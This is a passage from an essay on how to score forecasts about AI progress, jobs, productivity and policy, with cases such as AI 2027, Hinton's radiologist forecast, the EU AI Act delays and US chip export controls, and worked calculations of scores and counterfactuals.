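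The Metaculus question in the last row, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), has a stricter rule. A journal must accept and print the proof, so the question can stay open long after the mathematics is done. Its 17 forecasters were predicting how long publication would take as well as how fast AI would improve, so their median of 2035 can't be compared directly with the others. Judges should settle the question by the rule forecasters were given, but should not use it to measure how fast AI improved.

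A few people expected a result soon. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Yet the mathematics forecasts can mislead a judge who treats them as typical, because an audit in 2026 can prove a forecast for 2054 too late but not too early. The fair check is to score a complete list, such as the 39 tasks in Grace and colleagues' survey. These include installing the wiring in a new house (forecast as 17 years away) and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years), and nobody can yet say that the forecasts were too late for all of them. The panel's short-range forecasts don't have this problem, because the score at the end of 2026 could have come out above or below them.

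### Who did the grading, and what they counted

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Todd graded his own forecasts. People who grade their own forecasts can choose flattering measures after they know the results. The AI Futures Project made such choices in August 2026, when it dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions because they were old. This removed the weak SWE-bench result, so the rise from 0.65 to 0.75 reflects the changed list of predictions as well as faster progress.

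Nobody seems to have deliberately graded the scenario too favourably. The group chose the lower of its two averages in February and published a spreadsheet with every prediction. It also listed the scenario's misses, including a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects, which had not happened by mid-2026. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's forum post from autumn 2025, gave a more favourable score. It put reality one month behind the scenario after six months, a ratio of about 0.83. Still, a list of indicators and weights fixed in April 2025 would have removed the doubt about bias.

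Two of the group's indicators show how much the baseline matters:

- **Time horizon.** This is the length of coding task that AI can complete, as METR measures it. Measured against a central path from the group's original model, AI was on pace, at 1.04. Measured against the graph that the group had published, which contained an error, it was at 0.66. A judge should use the published graph, since that is what readers saw, and record the error separately.
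- **Coding speed-up.** The scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research noticeably in early 2025. Later evidence suggested a lower starting point, and the estimate for the end of 2025 was about what the group had first assumed for the beginning. Kokotajlo argued that this may grade the scenario too harshly, because progress during the year was real. He is right about the pace, but the scenario was still wrong about the level.

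The choice of benchmark matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of progress. Three showed a speed-up when models began to reason at length before answering. The fourth, based on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, so a judge who used only that measure would have found no acceleration. Reporting the spread across several unrelated measures is a better safeguard than arguing over which one is best.

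### A scenario is not a median

Critics sometimes treat *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a distribution has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 30% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the probability of arrival by the end of that year is only 35%, and the median is 2028.

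People who write a scenario around their most likely year should therefore expect events to move more slowly than the scenario more often than not, so a pace ratio of 0.75 is partly what they should have predicted. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than any person was 2030. If such a system arrives in late 2027, the scenario will have been less than a year too early, and his median more than two years too late.

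This defence works only for people who stated their medians at the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues also called the scenario their best guess and said their goal was accuracy, so readers had some reason to take it literally. A judge should score the scenario on its speed and the writers on the probabilities they gave for dates.

### When a benchmark fills up

FrontierMath can't show much more progress, because AI already solves 94% of it. Todd had expected 97% in 2030, and by then the score will be of little use for judging how far AI has gone beyond the test. SWE-bench Verified also has a ceiling. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model it had run, which may explain why a forecast of 88% was too high.

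METR is running out of hard tasks too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes a set with only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and the researcher's forecast for the end of that year already looked out of date.

When AI reaches the maximum score on a benchmark, we know only that its ability is at least that high. A judge can treat this like an event that has not yet happened, where we know only the earliest date it could occur. The judge can still score forecasts of a lower ability, but can't rank two forecasters who both expected AI to exceed that level.

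Once AI nears the top score on a test, harder tests replace it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts AI's success rate on well-defined research problems in mathematics at 90%. But on a newer FrontierMath list of 49 problems that nobody had solved, AI working alone had solved five by autumn 2026, and people working with AI had solved another five. AI's progress in the same field can therefore look almost complete or barely begun, depending on the test. Forecasters can prepare for this by naming the test they would use if AI nears the top score on the first one.

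### Benchmarks and use in the economy

A high benchmark score doesn't show that companies can use a system for real work. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are clean, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, unlike research on millions of lines of code. The International AI Safety Report makes the same point about software tests, which don't require a system to deal with missing information, limited resources or coordination with others.

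This objection limits what capability forecasts can prove, but a forecast of a score is still right or wrong by the score. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been both too low and too high. Revenue, which depends on customers paying for AI, rose faster than almost everyone expected, and the share of work tasks done with AI reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, when most forecasters on the panel had predicted 4%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and 0.6% did. Todd correctly agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

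## How should forecasts about jobs and productivity be scored while the effects are small?

Most well-known forecasts about AI, jobs and productivity still have years to run, so today's small effects can't settle them. A judge can score the forecasts that have reached their date and, for the rest, work out what should already be visible if they are right.

The table does this for four forecasts. The figures for the last two come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a study of AI and work in Denmark.

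| Forecast | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 | What should be visible by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Closed | AI outperforming radiologists, and little need to train new ones |
| Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, 2013: 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation | "Perhaps a decade or two" | No firm date | Machines able to do many of those jobs |
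| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | 1 to 5 years | Open until May 2030 | A clear fall in entry-level office work |
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024: AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth | 10 years | Open until 2034 | Almost nothing |

### Radiologists after ten years

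Hinton told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists now, and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. *Is the Singularity Near*, a web page that quotes him at length, includes his next sentence, which begins "It might be ten years". Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the talk to November 2016, so the ten years have just run out. A judge who left out the ten-year remark would have closed the whole forecast in 2021.

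The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was bad. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Radiology residency, the hospital training for new specialists, takes five or six years, so doctors who began it in 2016 despite Hinton's advice finished in time for a shortage.

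Hinton's prediction did better, though it was still late. AI tools can now read some images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*. But Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, notes that most of these tools look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. More general models are arriving, and Alibaba published one in the journal *Science* in September 2026. If we read "completely obvious" as 95%, the five-year claim has a Brier score of 0.90. Hinton gave no probability for ten years, so we can only say that the ten-year claim was right for some kinds of scan and wrong for the work as a whole.

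According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower reading fits what he said about deep learning, but not his advice. His claim to have been right about the direction should earn no credit, because he is defending it without a date.

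Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, which explains much of the gap between AI's effect on the task and its effect on the job. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose AI had halved the time that diagnosis takes, and the rest of the work had grown in step with the number of cases. Each case would need one-sixth less work, but hospitals would still need 4% more radiologists than in 2018 (5/6 × 1.25 = 1.04). If AI had done all the diagnosis, they would need 17% fewer. Law matters too, since the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

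Judges also have to count workers in the occupation the forecast was about. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts his remark with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners, but Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the results.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The history of bank tellers is a reason to be cautious about calling the radiologists' case finished. US banks began installing cash machines around 1970 and had about 400,000 of them by 2010, yet the economist James Bessen showed that the number of tellers rose from roughly 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Between 1988 and 2004, the average city branch went from about 20 tellers to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them, which nearly offset the cut in tellers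 per branch (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93).

For years, economists used this story to show that automation doesn't have to destroy jobs. Then customers moved to banking by phone, banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell to about 350,000 by the early 2020s.

Imagine a forecaster in 1980 who said that machines would eliminate at least a quarter of teller jobs. The verdict depends on the deadline:

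- **"Within 30 years"** was wrong, because there were more tellers in 2010 than in 1980.
- **"Within 45 years"** was right, because the number had fallen by about 30%.
- **"Eventually"** could not have failed at any date.

Cash machines probably had little to do with the later fall in the number of bank tellers, so a forecaster who had named them as the cause would have predicted the number correctly for the wrong reason. A judge who wants to test the reason has to include it in the resolution rule. The 30-year forecast is still wrong regardless of what happened afterwards, just as Hinton's will be even if the number of radiologists falls in the 2030s.

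### What the 47% figure claimed

Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Tellers got 98%, and physicians and surgeons 0.4%. Occupations rated above 70% made up 47% of US employment, which became one of the most quoted numbers about automation, often as a forecast of job losses. But Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Their figure covered jobs that machines could potentially take over within an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

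US payrolls have grown by more than 20 million since 2013. That refutes any prediction that half of all jobs would be gone by 2023, but it doesn't test Frey and Osborne's claim. To test it, a judge would have to find out how many of the occupations machines can now do in full. The answer depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers did instead of whole occupations, and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk.

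The ratings can also be scored by checking whether occupations with high ratings shrank relative to those with low ones. Tellers and physicians fit this pattern, but a fair check would use all 702 occupations. Some of the reasoning behind the ratings already looks wrong. Frey and Osborne treated creative work as hard to automate, but *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists now see AI holding down employment in fields including graphic design and marketing.

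### Could unemployment still reach 10% by 2030?

Amodei's warning is 18 months old, and US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That counts only slightly against him. If "one to five years" was an 80% range, with every moment in it equally likely and the remaining probability split equally before and after it, he gave about an 80% chance that nothing would have happened by now. If it was a 50% range, he gave 69%. The evidence therefore favours someone who said "never" by at most 1.45 to 1, and Amodei said only that AI *could* do this, so his own probability may have been much lower. Unemployment can also rise quickly, as it did from 5% to 10% in under two years during the 2007–09 recession.

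The early signs are more informative, though each has a flaw as a measure.

The unemployment rate counts only people looking for work. It fell in November partly because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Even if all of that million had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would be about 4.6%.

**Layoffs that companies blame on AI** totaled 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, by Goldman's count. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more Americans out of work, about 50 times as many. The monthly count also varies widely. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, so a judge would expect about 460,000 cuts a year based on the May figure and 15,000 based on October's. Layoff announcements miss companies that quietly stop hiring, and may include companies that blame AI for other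 mistakes. The economist Ilian Mihov calls AI an excuse for firms that hired too many people around the pandemic, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The investment boom hides some of the damage to jobs, if there is any. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that spending on data centres and the accompanying rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Data centres account for only about half of the GDP gain, because companies import most of the equipment. Without the boom, unemployment might now be 4.3%. Furman says the model is only one view, but it shows why a judge shouldn't treat growth that came from spending as evidence for a forecast of higher productivity.

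Amodei has since said that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. Under the rule for changed forecasts, that is a new view, so his May 2025 warning stays on the record until 2030. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) describes Goldman's forecast of little hiring and little firing through 2027, with AI displacing more workers after that. The first part can be scored at the end of 2027. The second part gives no size or date for the displacement, so scoring it could be deferred forever.

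### Young workers in exposed jobs

Amodei's other claim, about entry-level office jobs, has better data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They grouped occupations by *exposure*, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

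Employment of workers aged 22 to 25, however, fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so a count of layoffs would hardly show it.

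A year earlier the gap was 15%. If it keeps widening at that pace, it will reach about 36% by May 2030, so it would have to widen nearly twice as fast to reach 50% by then. This test is generous to Amodei's claim because it assumes AI caused the whole gap. It may also be too strict, since a steady pace would be a poor guide if AI keeps improving faster.

Judges can mistake a change in method for a change in the employment gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published a gap of 13%, then 16%, both adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison, which would have given 15% at the time of the first figure. Someone who compared 13% with 19% would therefore see a rise of six percentage points, when the like-for-like rise was four. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the adjusted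 estimates have become more sensitive to researchers' choices.

They don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard had data better suited to identifying the cause. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as customer support and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared people and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The number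 of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

If AI were replacing young workers at the firms that use it, those firms should have cut back on young workers more than other firms did, and the Danish result counts against that. It doesn't settle whether AI is replacing young workers in the United States, because the Danish records end in December 2024, 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap widened in between. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note problems with comparing firms by adoption. Companies that adopt AI may differ from the start, and others may stop hiring because they expect to adopt it soon. If Danish records through 2026 still showed the same decline at workplaces with and without AI, a general downturn in these occupations would be the likelier explanation.

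Other reviewers are cautious. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

Forecasters can ask separately how large a change will be and how much of it AI will have caused. "The gap on the ADP measure will be at least 25% in June 2028" will resolve on time, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their figures every month. "AI will have caused at least half of it" may stay in dispute for years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a forecast of the first kind, about the size of a change, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to make up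 about 7% of new hires at the 15 biggest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

Pay has moved even less than jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to shift average earnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that among people who lose their jobs, those aged 35 and over are hit hardest. A forecast that AI will "hurt workers" could therefore come true for tasks, hiring and pay in different years and for different people, so each needs its own date.

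### The productivity J-curve

Forecasters who expect large gains from AI often explain why those gains haven't appeared with the *productivity J-curve*, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2018. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, they first spend heavily on retraining staff and redesigning work. Statisticians count the hours that go into this but not the result, because firms don't sell their redesigned workflows. Measured productivity therefore dips at first, then rises steeply once the reorganisation starts to increase output.

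A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them work only on reorganising the firm around AI. From the fourth year, all 100 are back at their usual work and each produces 12% more.

| Year | Workers making output | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
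| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 112 | 112 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 5% in year 2 and rising by 18% in year 4, when it actually stayed flat and then rose by 12%. The J-curve therefore makes the statistics understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. Even the 12% overstates the gain in efficiency, because some of it is the return on the ten worker-years that the firm invested. If a normal return is 20% a year, that accounts for 2 of the 12 percentage points.

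Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would have put the level of US total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

Firms in an economy go through the curve at different times. According to 冯, Jason Furman, the Harvard economist behind the data-centre estimates, sorts them into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI, most have not really started, and perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. If 10% of firms were in year 2 of the example, 10% were in year 4 and the rest were unchanged, national productivity would be up by only 0.7%.

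In the Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that actively promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard see these tasks as signs of the early, low part of the J-curve. But a firm that reorganises around a technology that turns out to be useless will also go through a dip in productivity, so a judge can't tell from the dip alone whether the technology is useful.

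Two observations would count against the J-curve as an explanation for AI's missing gains. One is that firms that reorganised early still show no gain after several years, and firms that reorganised later look the same. The other is that surveys find little reorganisation. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found from a survey of US executives that AI use is widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive. Shallow use could mean that the gains are still to come, but it also means that there isn't much hidden investment to explain why they are missing.

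The third comes from arithmetic, because hidden spending lowers measured *growth* only while it is rising as a share of output. In year 3 of the example the firm still has five workers reorganising, and growth is zero on both measures. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for five years, firms would have to raise their hidden spending to 5% of GDP. By Furman's figures that would be about $1.7 trillion a year, twice what companies now spend on data centres and the equipment in them. It would be like one worker in twenty doing nothing but reorganising. That would show up in surveys of working time, so a forecaster who still blames the J-curve in 2030 should be able to point to it there.

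### Has the upturn begun?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). A judge can test this claim because it dates the harvest phase. If that phase began in 2025, productivity growth should stay high in 2026 and 2027.

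The evidence so far is mostly against an AI productivity boom. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate, made before the official figures came out, that output per hour grew about 1.9% in 2025, just under the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the measured boom disappears after correcting for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Mihov told Yicai in July that productivity growth had slowed in 2026 and that total factor productivity was now falling.

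One or two years of data are too noisy to refute Brynjolfsson's J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms adapt to a new technology and rises later, in a "harvest" phase. But if the harvest began in 2025, a poor 2026 can't be evidence of the dip. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain both good and bad years should say beforehand which they expect.

Furman calculates that output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total. If growth would otherwise have been 1.5% a year, the extra growth adds up to about 4%, so AI would account for roughly an eighth of it. A judge who credited AI with all of it would overstate its effect about eightfold. In November Furman described the signs of AI in productivity as "debatable and not large". He expects growth to settle at about 2.5% a year,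 well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for, but he didn't tell Yicai when that would happen.

### Scoring a forecast of almost nothing

Acemoglu forecast very small effects, which is consistent with what has appeared so far. But almost everyone expected little by 2026, so the result doesn't favour him over the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, whose forecasts for the following decades are much higher.

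Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise annual total factor productivity growth by less than 0.07 percentage points may be hard to test even in 2034. Suppose this growth typically varies by 1.5 points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The ten-year average would still be uncertain by about 0.5 points (1.5 ÷ √10). The official figures therefore could not distinguish the forecast effect from zero, or from an effect several times as large, though they could probably reveal an effect of a full point or more.

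Acemoglu's forecast is easier to check in parts. Multiplying the share of tasks that AI could help with (19.9%), the saving on each (27%) and labour's share of costs (57%) gives the 3% mentioned earlier. But he expected firms to find AI worth using for only 23% of those tasks within ten years, which cuts the total gain to 0.7%.

The 23% can already be compared with data. It implies that AI would be doing about 4.6% of all tasks by 2034, while the panel's measure of work tasks done with AI's help was 5.7% at the end of 2025. Todd expects 12% by 2027. The measures differ, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a task has not handed it over. But if 5.7% replaced 4.6% in the calculation, the gain would be 0.9%, more than Acemoglu allowed for the whole decade. US firms are also adopting AI faster than they predicted. According to Lichtenberg, a quarter of workplaces now use it, 2.3 percentage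 points more than they had forecast six months earlier.

His figure for savings could be too high. If workers save much less than 27% on the tasks where they use AI, or don't turn the time they save into output, his total could still be right. So far his assumption about adoption looks too low and his assumption about savings is untested. A judge can record both findings now, eight years before the forecast closes.

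## How should policy forecasts be scored when the forecast can change the outcome?

A forecast about AI policy can concern what lawmakers will do or what their rules will achieve. Judges can usually settle the first kind from official documents, although these leave more room for dispute than one might expect. The second kind is much harder to settle, because nobody can see what would have happened without the policy. People in power may act on either kind of forecast and so change whether it comes true.

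### Adopted, in force and applied

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the first kind of forecast. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and lawmakers have since moved some of the dates. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists the changes.

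| Rules | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

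A 2023 forecast that the EU would adopt the AI Act by the end of 2024 was right, but a 2024 forecast that the Act's rules for hiring software would apply from August 2026 was wrong, even though it only repeated the law. An amendment postponing those rules came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply.

Anyone writing a forecasting question about a law therefore needs to specify which stage of the law counts. On Metaculus, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* The question resolved Yes on 12 July 2024, when the EU published the Act, but the duties for makers of these models began more than a year later.

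By September 2025, a forecaster who was following the work on technical standards had good reason to doubt that the high-risk date would hold. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following these official standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026.

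The Commission's own statements were a worse guide. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Reuters, 2025) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier telling journalists on 4 July 2025, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Less than five months later, the Commission proposed a delay. Regnier may have been describing its position accurately at the time. But officials who admit that a deadline could slip give companies a reason to stop preparing, so they are likely to deny it whether or not a delay is coming, and their denial should hardly change a forecaster's probability of a delay.

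*Is the EU AI Act Delayed?* (2026), by Modulos, which sells compliance software, contains a forecast that a judge can score. Talks between the European Parliament and the member states' governments on the delay broke down on 28 April 2026. The next day Modulos gave a 30% chance to a quick deal in May, 25% to a summer deal after the old deadline had passed, 15% to a deal that split the package in two, and 30% to no deal before 2 August. Negotiators agreed in May, so the log score (lower is better) is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. Giving each outcome 25% would have scored 1.39. A deal in late August would have fitted both the second and fourth outcomes, but this overlap didn't matter because the deal came in May.

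Sources disagree on when the EU adopted the delay. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. Cooley says that lawmakers adopted the final text on 29 June, and the European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May, which is probably a mistake. A question asking whether the EU would adopt the delay by the end of June would have resolved Yes by Cooley's date and No by the date on the law.

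It can also be unclear whether a rule applies. BHRRC's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, from a human rights organisation, reports that lawmakers did not postpone a separate article requiring companies to register high-risk systems in a public database. Companies may therefore have had to register from August 2026, although this requirement appears to have been delayed to late 2027. Question writers can avoid such disputes by naming the article they mean.

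A delay also affects forecasts of what a law will achieve. Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that the Act would reduce discrimination by hiring software by the end of 2028. The forecaster expected the rules to have been in place for 29 months by then, but it will now be 13. A judge should still score the forecast at the end of 2028, because the risk of delay was part of what the forecaster had to judge. But if the forecaster had also predicted a reduction within 29 months of the rules applying, a judge could score that in 2030 and see whether the forecaster had misjudged the politics or the law's effect.

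### Did DeepSeek show that the chip controls had failed?

US export controls on advanced chips are a harder case. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on processing power and on how fast they exchange data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, because after 27 months of restrictions DeepSeek seemed either not to need the restricted chips or to be able to get them anyway.

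Defenders of the controls disputed the cost and the timing. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, explained to Congress in *Written Testimony* that the headline cost left out the hundreds of experiments before the final training run, the fine-tuning after it and the computing needed to serve users. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that a cheap model was to be expected because the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million to train would cost about $8 million a year later.

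The timing argument was that DeepSeek had built its models with chips it already had. According to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, Amodei pointed out that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips included some from before the restrictions, some still legal to sell and perhaps some from unofficial channels. The next generation of AI would need millions of chips, at least 20 times as many. Data centres also take years to build, so a limit on chip sales affects the models that companies train years later more than the ones they are about to release.

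The two sides therefore expected different things in 2026. If the controls had already failed, Chinese companies should have stayed close to American ones however strictly the US limited sales. If the controls worked with a lag, the gap should have widened as the old chips became inadequate, as long as the US kept the controls in place. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei described two possible worlds for 2026–27, one in which both the US and China had very powerful AI and one in which only the US and its allies did. He thought the outcome depended on whether China could get millions of chips. In the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one writer objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. One reply was that China would probably still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale.

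The policy then changed before anyone could test it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reported in January that President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Amodei called this a "major mistake". As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

Critics can cite that result as evidence that four years of restrictions have gained only a few months. Defenders can say that China is still behind, and that if it catches up in 2027, the H200 sales will be to blame. Amodei's forecast is more testable than most because it has a condition (whether China gets millions of chips) and a period that ends in December 2027. But he gave no probability for either branch. If he had given an 80% chance of a US lead if China didn't get the chips, and China had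 caught up without them, his Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.64.

### The world without the policy

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and we can observe only what happened. The table shows what the effect could be if Chinese models are six months behind.

| Gap if there had been no controls | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|
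| 2 months | Added 4 months to the US lead |
| 6 months | None |
| 9 months, because the controls pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently | Cut the US lead by 3 months |

The forecast "China will be at least three months behind in 2026" can be scored now. Even perfect data on every model wouldn't let us score "the controls will put China at least three months further behind", because we can't observe what the gap would have been without the controls. For the same reason, R1 showed that the gap was small in January 2025 but was only weak evidence for or against the controls working.

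Researchers can estimate what would have happened without a policy when many similar places adopt it at different times. China is a single case, so the best available test is to look at the steps between the policy and its outcome. If the export controls mattered because they limited chips, Chinese companies should train noticeably larger models once H200s arrive in quantity. If they don't, chips were probably not the main constraint. The AI Act will offer a slightly better comparison, because hiring software comes under the high-risk rules eight months before medical devices do, though the two industries may change for other reasons in those months.

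### "If" is not the same as "because"

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by making a conditional forecast, as economists did when they forecast growth under different scenarios for AI progress. But a conditional forecast is not a forecast of a policy's effect. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes simply because a bad economy would help the Democrats win and then continue. Voters could not learn from that forecast, even if it were correct, what the Democrats would do to the economy.

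The same thing can happen with AI laws. Imagine 100 countries, half of which already face many dangerous uses of AI. Those 50 are more likely to pass a safety law, and the law reduces the chance of a serious incident in any country that passes it.

| | Countries with the law | Of these, had an incident | Countries without the law | Of these, had an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
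| Low danger | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Total | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

If all 100 countries passed the law, the incident rate would be 25%, and if none did, it would be 40%. But a forecaster asked for the chance of an incident if a country passes the law, and if it does not, earns the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by answering 34% and 28%. A legislator who read those answers as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that it causes incidents.

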